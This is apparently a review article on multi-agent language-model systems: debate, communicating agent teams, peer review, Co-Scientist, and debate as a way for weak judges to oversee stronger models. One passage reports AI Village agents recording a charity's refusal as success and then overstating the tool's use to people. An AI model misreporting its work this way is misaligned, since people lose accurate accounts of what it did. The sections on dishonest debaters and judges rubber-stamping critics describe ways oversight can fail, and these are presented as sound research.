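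When told which member was most expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A real team would rarely have that information, since the best member changed from question to question. Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1%, but this figure compares unaided discussion with a perfect choice among the members' answers. On the benchmark with the 41.1% loss, the team scored 28% and its best member 29%.

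### Can confidence and diversity repair debate?

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) accepts that ordinary debate behaves like a martingale, meaning that discussion doesn't, on average, move agents toward the right answer. It proposes two changes. The first is to start with more varied answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. This raises the chance of success, but the discussion itself still brings no average improvement. The second is for agents to state their confidence and give more weight to confident peers. If more confident agents are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer then tends to rise with each round.

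In the copying example, suppose that agents are twice as likely to copy a peer who is twice as confident. If the two right agents are the more confident ones, the chance of copying a right answer rises from 2/3 to 4/5. If the wrong agent is more confident, the chance falls to 1/2, so the method depends on well-calibrated confidence.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that its methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Two earlier results suggest that the quality of the confidence scores is crucial. When Du and colleagues asked copies how confident they were, the copies reported high confidence in every answer, even when they disagreed. Wu and colleagues let agents see each other's confidence scores and found no significant effect on accuracy. They also found that, other things being equal, puzzles with no clear initial majority ended with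 better answers, which supports the case for diversity.

Good confidence scores would also help a vote, because each agent's answer could count in proportion to its confidence. A more varied set of first answers could help a vote too. To show that discussion itself improves answers, an experiment would have to compare it with a vote that has both advantages.

Another approach is to change the agents' goal. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents told to seek consensus filter out informative disagreements and settle too early. They instead encouraged agents to send informative and truthful messages, and this consistently beat earlier forms of debate at tasks such as finding errors.

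Many other debate designs remain untested. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same pattern, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides the result. Researchers had adopted this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. The poor results for debate mainly concern this pattern.

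### Debate inside one model

Newer models may already simulate a discussion on their own. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models that write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason better partly because they imitate a dialogue between several perspectives.

In training experiments, researchers rewarded a model only for accurate reasoning, and it developed more conversational behaviour without being told to. Models first trained on examples written as conversations then improved substantially faster than models first trained on monologues. This suggests that a conversational format can help even when only one model takes part.

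It also makes a second model harder to justify. If one model can raise an objection and answer it within its own reasoning, an identical copy may add little beyond another random attempt. A different model could still contribute knowledge the first one lacks, or detect a mistake the first one tends to repeat.

Most of the experiments on debate can't show how much these advantages would help a reasoning model. Many used models that wrote only short answers, and Choi and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens. A copy that has rushed its answer has more to gain from reconsidering it, whether or not another model prompts it to. A better test would let one reasoning model think for as long as two debating models do in total, and include pairs of different models as well as pairs of copies.

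## When does a team of communicating agents beat agents working alone?

The models in most debate experiments had no way to check an answer, so a mistake could spread as easily as a correct solution. Agents that play games or write programs can test whether an idea works. If one finds a better method, it can tell the others while they are still searching.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of communicating agents with best-of-k, the best result from the same number of agents working alone. The teams did better on three tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, and slightly worse on a fourth.

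### How the teams shared their work

All agents in a team ran the same model with the same instructions, and nobody assigned them roles. Each agent had its own input and working folder. Every agent could at any time read and add to the team's shared log of findings, list of evidence against ideas, and record of scores.

At the start, each agent claimed a numbered folder. The operating system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents could get the same number. Each agent then wrote down its planned approach and read the others' plans. An agent had to pick a different approach if a lower-numbered agent had already chosen the same one.

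Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each opened a separate version of the code and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The agents tested every attempt, recorded its score, and posted findings in enough detail for others to reproduce them. An agent was supposed to keep its own approach unless another had clearly beaten it on a measured and reproduced result, its own was stuck, or time was running out. Even then, it had to keep one real difference so that the team wouldn't repeat the same search. An agent whose score hadn't improved in three attempts was supposed to switch to a fundamentally different method. The software enforced only the folder numbering, and the other rules were instructions in the prompt.

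### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar grid games in which an agent has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. Each game has six to ten levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Park and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents play 25 of these games. On each level, an agent could take up to five times as many actions as a person needed. Every team member played its own copy of the game, so a teammate's success didn't clear the level for anyone else. But an agent could read how a teammate had cleared a level and repeat the moves.

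A game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level. The percentages are averages over all 25 games, from 64 solo trials per game and 20 trials for each team size.

| Number of agents | Working alone, best result | Communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams' advantage grew as the games went on. Teams of five got within five levels of the end in 64% of trials, compared with 53% for the best of five independent agents. The teams reached the end 3.6 times as often.

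Two games account for nearly all of the gain in solved games. In LP85, no agent succeeded in 64 solo trials, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. In FT09, the success rate rose from 40% for the best of five solo agents to 100% for the team. Teams of five solved two other games in 15% and 20% of trials, and never solved the remaining 21. They got further on average in 18 of the 25 games, and where they fell behind, it was by less than one level.

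The comparison with 33 independent agents is also less reliable than it sounds, because solo agents solved each of the two occasional games only once in 64 trials. A random group of 33 of those trials has a 52% chance of including the one success, which is how 33 independent agents catch up with the team's average. With one more solo success in each game, about 21 agents would have been enough. But none of the solo trials solved LP85, which the team could solve, so adding more of them would not have closed that gap.

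Newer models don't need a team for these games. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark. They chose an older model because communication can't help a model that already solves everything. The result therefore applies to a model working near the limit of its ability.

### What the communication cost

By the end, a team of three had used about 8 million output tokens and a team of five about 24 million, nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents. But adding independent agents until they matched the team used 3.8 times the team's tokens for a team of three and 4.9 times for a team of five.

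Independent agents did better than communicating teams until each agent had produced about 400,000 output tokens, because team members used some of their effort to read and write messages and avoid overlap before they had much to share.

Park and colleagues also varied the number of actions agents could take in two games, LP85 and SB26. A single agent with five times the usual allowance never solved SB26, while teams of five solved it in 15% of trials. But five agents sharing one agent's usual allowance did worse than one agent using it alone, and on LP85 none of them got past the first level. Each agent needed enough actions to discover something useful to report.

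Communication helped both the ordinary members of a team and the best one. ARC-AGI-3 has a second score, which compares how many actions an agent needs with how many a person needs. Solo agents averaged 3.8% on this score, and the best of five solo agents averaged 8.8%. The average member of a communicating team of five scored 8.9%. Some of this gain probably comes from repeating a teammate's moves, which takes fewer actions than discovering them.

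The teams differed from the solo agents in two ways besides exchanging messages. Their extra prompt told them never to stop early and to change methods when they were stuck, which could also help an agent working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, the software also made agents wait when they were ahead of their teammates, and they could study the game and read the log while waiting. A solo agent with the same advice and pauses would have been a stricter baseline.

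### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

The second task was to write a program that packs polyominoes (shapes made of equal squares, like Tetris pieces) into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the share of the rectangle that the pieces filled, averaged over 70 hidden test cases. Agents could submit programs as often as they liked and see the score each time.

Park and colleagues ran 60 agents alone and another 60 in 20 teams of three, for three hours each. The best program from a solo agent scored 0.883, and the best from a team scored 0.945. The previous record was 0.894, set by four communicating agents in the CORAL system. *CORAL* (2026) reports that its teams found solutions that no single agent found, even when given four times the computation.

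The log of the best run shows how the agents built on each other's work. Early methods placed each piece as low as possible, but they left enclosed gaps, and scores stalled near 0.80. One agent proposed placing pieces where they would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description, rebuilt the method without looking at the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares, so that pieces would fit snugly into the corners.

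Giving solo agents more time didn't close the gap. In runs of up to 72 hours, the best solo programs reached 0.891 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.893 with Claude Opus 4.6, while the best teams of four reached 0.910 and 0.922. But each model had only two team trials, and even the best teams scored below the 0.945 that three Sonnet agents had reached in three hours. Team results evidently vary a lot, and we can't infer much about a typical team from the best runs alone.

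In the third task, agents had to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The size included the code and the network's weights, after compression. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together for 96 hours got the program down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working alone reached 3,160. The best human solution took 2,461 bytes, but this was an open-source model that Park and colleagues had compressed themselves, so people might do better if they competed at the task.

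Here too the team started slowly, trailing for about the first hour. Then one agent designed a network that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Much later, that agent had a version of 1,993 bytes, while the team's best was 1,970. It combined its version with a teammate's more compact final layer and got 1,959 bytes. The teammate then reordered some of the stored numbers and saved two more bytes. The agents clearly combined their discoveries, but this was only one team, so nobody knows how often other teams would do as well.

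### Verified progress sharing

Park and colleagues call the mechanism behind these results "verified progress sharing." Once a test confirms that a discovery is an improvement, every agent can continue from it.

Suppose a task has two steps. One agent needs one hour for the first step and nine for the second, and another needs eight hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each finishes in ten hours. If they share each step as soon as one of them completes it, they finish in 1 + 2 = 3 hours. In general, if Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for step j, the finishing times are:

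- best independent agent: minᵢ (Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ)
- communicating team: Σⱼ (minᵢ Xᵢⱼ)

The team is never slower in this model, and its advantage can be very large when there are many steps of unpredictable length. Suppose a task has ten steps, each agent takes an hour per step on average, and a discovery is equally likely at any moment. The table shows the chance that five agents finish within five hours.

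| How the five agents work | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Separately, and the best one counts | 15% |
| Sharing every step, with five different searches | more than 99.9% |
| Sharing every step, but with only two different searches | 54% |
| Sharing every step, but all with the same search | 3% |

The last row shows why the team's rules require different approaches. If all five agents follow the same path, they do no better than one agent, and worse than five that never talk. The model leaves out the resources that communication uses, and it assumes that agents can recognise progress and immediately use each other's discoveries.

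With only one step, the first two rows would be the same, because there would be no partial progress to share. Park and colleagues use this to explain their result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands. A single agent succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks, a communicating pair on 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents on 62.4%. The official test runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks they can use before then can be incomplete. For example, in a task about setting up a mailing list, the available check covers subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements.

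The 1.7-point difference amounts to one or two tasks, and there were only two team trials. The independent pair also had an advantage because it produced two finished results and could be credited with whichever scored better on the official test, while the team produced only one. The explanation is consistent with debate failing to beat voting, but it needs a more direct test, such as running the packing task with the scores hidden until the end.

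### Several small teams or one large one

If communication helps five agents, it might help a hundred even more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using 12 automatically scored tasks that ranged from speeding up graphics-chip programs to writing computer-checkable proofs. Most of their agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours. Team members shared a forum and had no manager.

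A team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. With 100 agents, the best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on a difficult proof, where the best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. Between 64 and 100 agents, the team's score fell every time. They explain this with a simple model in which scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N independent attempts then scores, on average,

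μ + σ × a

where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. That is a gain of 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. One large team is a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from picking the best of several.

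The model predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It works less well when scores are far from a bell curve, for example when many agents fail completely.

Adding a manager that assigned the work made teams worse. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teamwork on tasks it could already do easily, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. At the same price, teams of the small model scored higher than five agents running the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks and lower on the other four.

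Agents can share information and still search in different places. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask their peers for help with a specific problem. On AppWorld, one of its two benchmarks, they explored in more varied ways than agents that never communicated. On WebShop, the other, their searches overlapped slightly more, but together they still looked at more products.

### Tasks that suit a team

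All these experiments gave larger teams more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead kept the total computation fixed, so each member of a team had less. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that discussed the task with each other, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The table shows the relative change from the single agent's score for the best and worst kinds of team.

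| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second looks through company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. In crafting, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another. Both were available to every agent at once, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

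The silent teams did worse than the other teams on every task except the command-line ones. But they were a much weaker baseline than best-of-k, because the software joined their outputs without voting or checking. Even so, they beat the single agent by 57% on financial analysis, so most of the 81% gain there didn't require communication.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. There are exceptions. On office tasks, agents that talked to each other still gained 6%, although a single agent scored 63%. The statistical model behind the estimate picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back to test it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

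The results conflict less with Park and colleagues' than they first appear to. Five agents that had to share one agent's allowance also lost on ARC-AGI-3. When each had a full allowance, they could do well on tasks that don't divide into separate parts, because they took turns improving the same solution. A team may therefore be worth using when more computation is available and a single agent has stopped making progress, but a poor way to use limited computation.

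### Failures of communication

A model that can solve a problem alone may be unable to solve it with a copy of itself. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move. For comparison, one copy worked alone with both maps.

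Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. A single copy had all the information the pair had, so pairing gave no advantage that could make up for the effort of communicating. But the failures were often basic. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

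The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. When o3 started a conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When GPT-4.1 mini started, they scored 0.62, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. Two copies of a weaker model also did better when o3 wrote only their opening message.

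Agents that understand each other can also fail to share important facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

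The AI Village, a public project, offers an informal look at agents working together over longer periods. Its 27 agents, from different companies, work eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents write detailed guides and lessons for each other but rarely read them, and then relearn the same lessons. When a charity politely turned down a tool they had built, the agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end, they were telling people that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The Village has no control group, so these are only examples, but they show how sharing can spread an error when nothing in the process tests it.

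### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest known result from communicating agents came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

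OpenAI divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Agents could send messages only within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens.

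The credit is disputed. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this.

The proof is correct, but that doesn't show how much the agents' messages contributed. OpenAI doesn't report a run in which the same number of agents worked without communicating, and several other things could explain the success. The agents used a new model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the work. Researchers gave the agents a proof that nearly 100 agents had found earlier, in about 50 hours, for a simpler set of equations. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.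 According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

A team's total number of discoveries can be misleading even when compared with the total from independent agents. Anthropic had 45 communicating agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while independent agents found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within the main parts of each project. About half of the team's discoveries came from outside those parts. Within them, the team and the independent agents found a similar number of flaws per token.

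A fair test on Navier–Stokes would give agents working alone the same model, earlier proof and number of tokens as the communicating team, then check any complete proofs they produced. One such run would be expensive, and a single success or failure would be weak evidence of how likely either approach is to succeed. Researchers could learn more by repeating the comparison many times on easier open problems, letting only some groups exchange messages.

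## Can models judge and correct one another's work?

The agents that packed polyominoes could submit a program and see its score. A medical hypothesis or a research plan has no such score, and the only quick check may be another model's opinion. A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful if it rarely approves wrong answers, so the value of that opinion depends largely on how well language models find faults in each other's work.

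### Peer review

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, borrowed the procedure of academic journals. Three copies of GPT-3.5 each wrote a solution to a problem. Each copy was then told to review the other two solutions, one at a time, examining the reasoning step by step and rating its confidence in its feedback from 1 to 10. Finally, each copy read the reviews of its work along with its peers' solutions and answered again. A majority vote decided the final answer.

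The table gives average scores over ten sets of questions on maths, common sense and symbolic puzzles.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One copy | 77.6% |
| One copy that corrects its own answer | 65.6% |
| Majority vote | 80.4% |
| Cooperative debate | 80.5% |
| Peer review | 82.5% |

Peer review scored highest on all ten sets. But it takes 12 model calls per question (three solutions, six reviews and three revisions). The fair comparison would be a vote among at least 12 solutions, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

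One of their examples shows how a group can correct a mistake even when the reviews are wrong. The problem asks for the total number of eggs in two baskets, one holding 10 and the other twice as many. One copy took 10 to be the total and, after some rounding, answered 9. Two other copies had solved the problem correctly, but both approved this reasoning, with confidence scores of 9 and 7. The first copy gave its reviews of their solutions a confidence score of 10 and switched to the right answer, 30. Without confidence scores, it stuck with 9.

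Confidence scores raised accuracy slightly on all six maths sets but helped on only one of the other four. Xu and colleagues manually checked 600 reviews from each of two sets and found that the copies usually reported confidence of 80% or more, although far fewer than 80% of those reviews were correct.

They also paired different models on grade-school maths. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.4% to 83.0% after it exchanged reviews with Claude Instant, whose score rose only from 85.4% to 86.0%. Even after revising, GPT-3.5 scored below Claude Instant working alone. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had similar scores but disagreed on 35% of the questions. After exchanging reviews, they improved by 7.4 and 2.4 points.

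### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist applies peer review to research ideas. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all run the company's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents then work in a loop:

- A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
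- A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty.
- A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates, and picks a winner each time.
- An evolution agent combines, simplifies or otherwise refines the top-ranked hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament.

Another agent groups similar ideas and removes duplicates. A sixth looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them to the other agents as advice.

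Each hypothesis receives an Elo rating, as chess and Go players do. Across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than the best from earlier. Gottweis and colleagues call this self-improvement, but a model picks the winners, without fixed rules like those of Go. The agents also learn which arguments won earlier comparisons, so ratings could rise because the hypotheses get better or because they get better at winning the model's comparisons.

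Co-Scientist's advantage was smaller when human experts judged its output than when language models did. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals that the experts had set. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ranking would have given 2.5. When four language models did the ranking on 15 goals, all four put Co-Scientist first. Two of these judges came from OpenAI, so Gemini models favoring their own writing can't be the whole explanation. Language models from different companies may favor the same kind of proposal.

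### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers tested some of Co-Scientist's ideas in experiments that no model could influence. Most of the experiments concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and used cells grown in the laboratory. Others used miniature livers grown from human cells to look for ways to reduce scarring.

| Proposal | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
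| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 | 6 worked better together than expected in at least one of two cell lines, and 2 did so in both |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Drugs aimed at 2 of them reduced scarring |

According to a caption in the paper, experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses, but these results show otherwise. The successes are also preliminary. Of the drugs without earlier evidence, only KIRA6 worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while a line of non-cancerous cells needed 180. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would also harm the non-cancerous cells.

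In a third project, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the pieces use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct new idea, although the scientists chose a question they knew had an answer within reach.

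*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls Co-Scientist a rare case of an idea-generating system whose proposals had some laboratory support, beyond being judged novel. However, these experiments provide little evidence about the tournament, because experts chose which of the highly ranked drugs to test and nobody tested low-ranked ones for comparison. A list of drugs from a single model might have done as well.

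More recent designs use experimental results to update the ranking. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a biology system, a model compares every pair of hypotheses, and a formula divides attention between promising ideas and neglected ones, much as AlphaGo Zero's search does with moves. When the evidence can't distinguish between two explanations, the system proposes an experiment that could. It re-evaluates the hypotheses after the results are reviewed, so a persuasive but false idea can fall in the ranking.

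### Judged debate

A reviewer, like a model in a cooperative debate, loses nothing by approving a bad solution. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a game that gives models a reason to look for mistakes. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, gives these rules:

1. Two copies of a strong model receive a question, and each commits to an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
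3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Debate is meant to let a judge supervise machines that know more than the judge does. Irving compared it to the self-play that trains Go programs, since each debater improves by exposing the other's weaknesses.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a debater states a false total for a ledger of 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to check only one entry. The opponent disputes the total, so the first debater has to give a subtotal for each half. The judge can confirm that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If they do, at least one must be false, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then has to divide that half in two, and so on. After ten divisions only one entry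 is in dispute, and the judge looks it up. An honest debater would pass the same questioning because all of its subtotals would be true.

The 2018 paper connects this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is working out who wins a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. A judge who only checks a single written proof is limited to NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to verify, such as finding the factors of 8051. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

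Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the judge has to get the last step right. A dishonest debater may also spread a lie over an argument so complicated that an honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. Later theoretical work has tried to address these problems, for example by designing debates that an honest model can win with modest computation against a dishonest one that has far more.

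Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate with images of handwritten digits. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an example in which one model argued that an image showed a 5 and the other that it showed a 6. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a weaker model that could not see the rest of the image. After six turns, the judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport one, so the experiment did not test a kind of lying that is easy in language.

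### Debates between language models

Tests with language models became practical in 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge was a weaker model that couldn't read the story, though in some versions it could see verified quotations. After the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive, judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate.

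The 54% is a low baseline. It comes from consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In experiments of this kind, researchers assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. The debaters could also read a story that the judge could not, and the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read it too. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the judge information rather than from exposing bad arguments.

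Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including maths, science and questions about images. Quanta Magazine reports that debate always improved accuracy, which is true when the comparison is with an adviser who has to defend an assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate gave mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges were also swayed by irrelevant features, such as which debater spoke last.

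### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, examined the solution and either agreed or disagreed. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison with a single adviser, the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

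The first experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A longer account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added more than 700 competition maths problems. Every problem had a known answer or a test, so the researchers could check whether the judges were right.

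They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. The F1 score for right solutions is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of right solutions the judge approves, b is the number of wrong ones it approves and c is the number of right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

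| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Single adviser | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
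| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat the single adviser in five of the eight pairings and made no reliable difference in the other three. The five gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. On code and logic, most of the improvement came from judges that stopped approving wrong solutions. On code, adding a second independent adviser still produced worse results than debate, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain debate's advantage there.

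One of the five successes is less impressive when compared with judges that saw only the solution. With gpt-oss on maths, debate scored 0.746 against the adviser's 0.682, but the judge did just as well (0.750) with no arguments. The adviser had persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers, and debate only brought the score back up. Debate clearly beat both alternatives in the other four pairings.

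A single critique also did about as well as a full debate in every pairing that benefited, so the part of the procedure that worked looks more like peer review than like the 2018 game.

### The ability threshold

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge's ability is above a threshold that depends on the subject. This ability is different from being able to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash gained a great deal from debate on logic puzzles, though it could solve only 12.5% of them by itself, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

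For a judge, the useful skill is checking what the critic says. Among correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that the judges that benefited had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of full debates. With gpt-oss, the judge did so in 82% of cases after hearing a single adviser but in only 31% after a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

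The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On code, the critics in the two unsuccessful pairings had almost no such advantage, so they could do little to help their judges. There are too few pairings yet to separate the effect of this advantage from that of the judge's tendency to check, or either effect from that of general ability.

Even the successful judges may have deferred to the critic more than they checked its work. On code and logic, their scores came within three points of the critic's. In the cases that Elasky and colleagues break down, the larger Qwen judge judged 87.5% of the relevant solutions correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues think much of this gap is "rubber stamping". If so, the critic's verdict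 could replace the judge's with little loss, and the judge provides little protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic.

A commenter on their post raised the related objection that, because the critic is free to agree, the procedure is more like an elaborate grading system than a debate between opponents. It doesn't test what happens when a capable model tries hard to defend a lie, the situation the 2018 proposal was meant for.

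### Blind spots and favouritism

All eight pairings used models from the same family. A critic trained on much the same data as the proposer may overlook the same mistakes, and even models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a post by the AI data company Toloka, reports a similar pattern for agents that must follow business policies. When models from two laboratories failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%.

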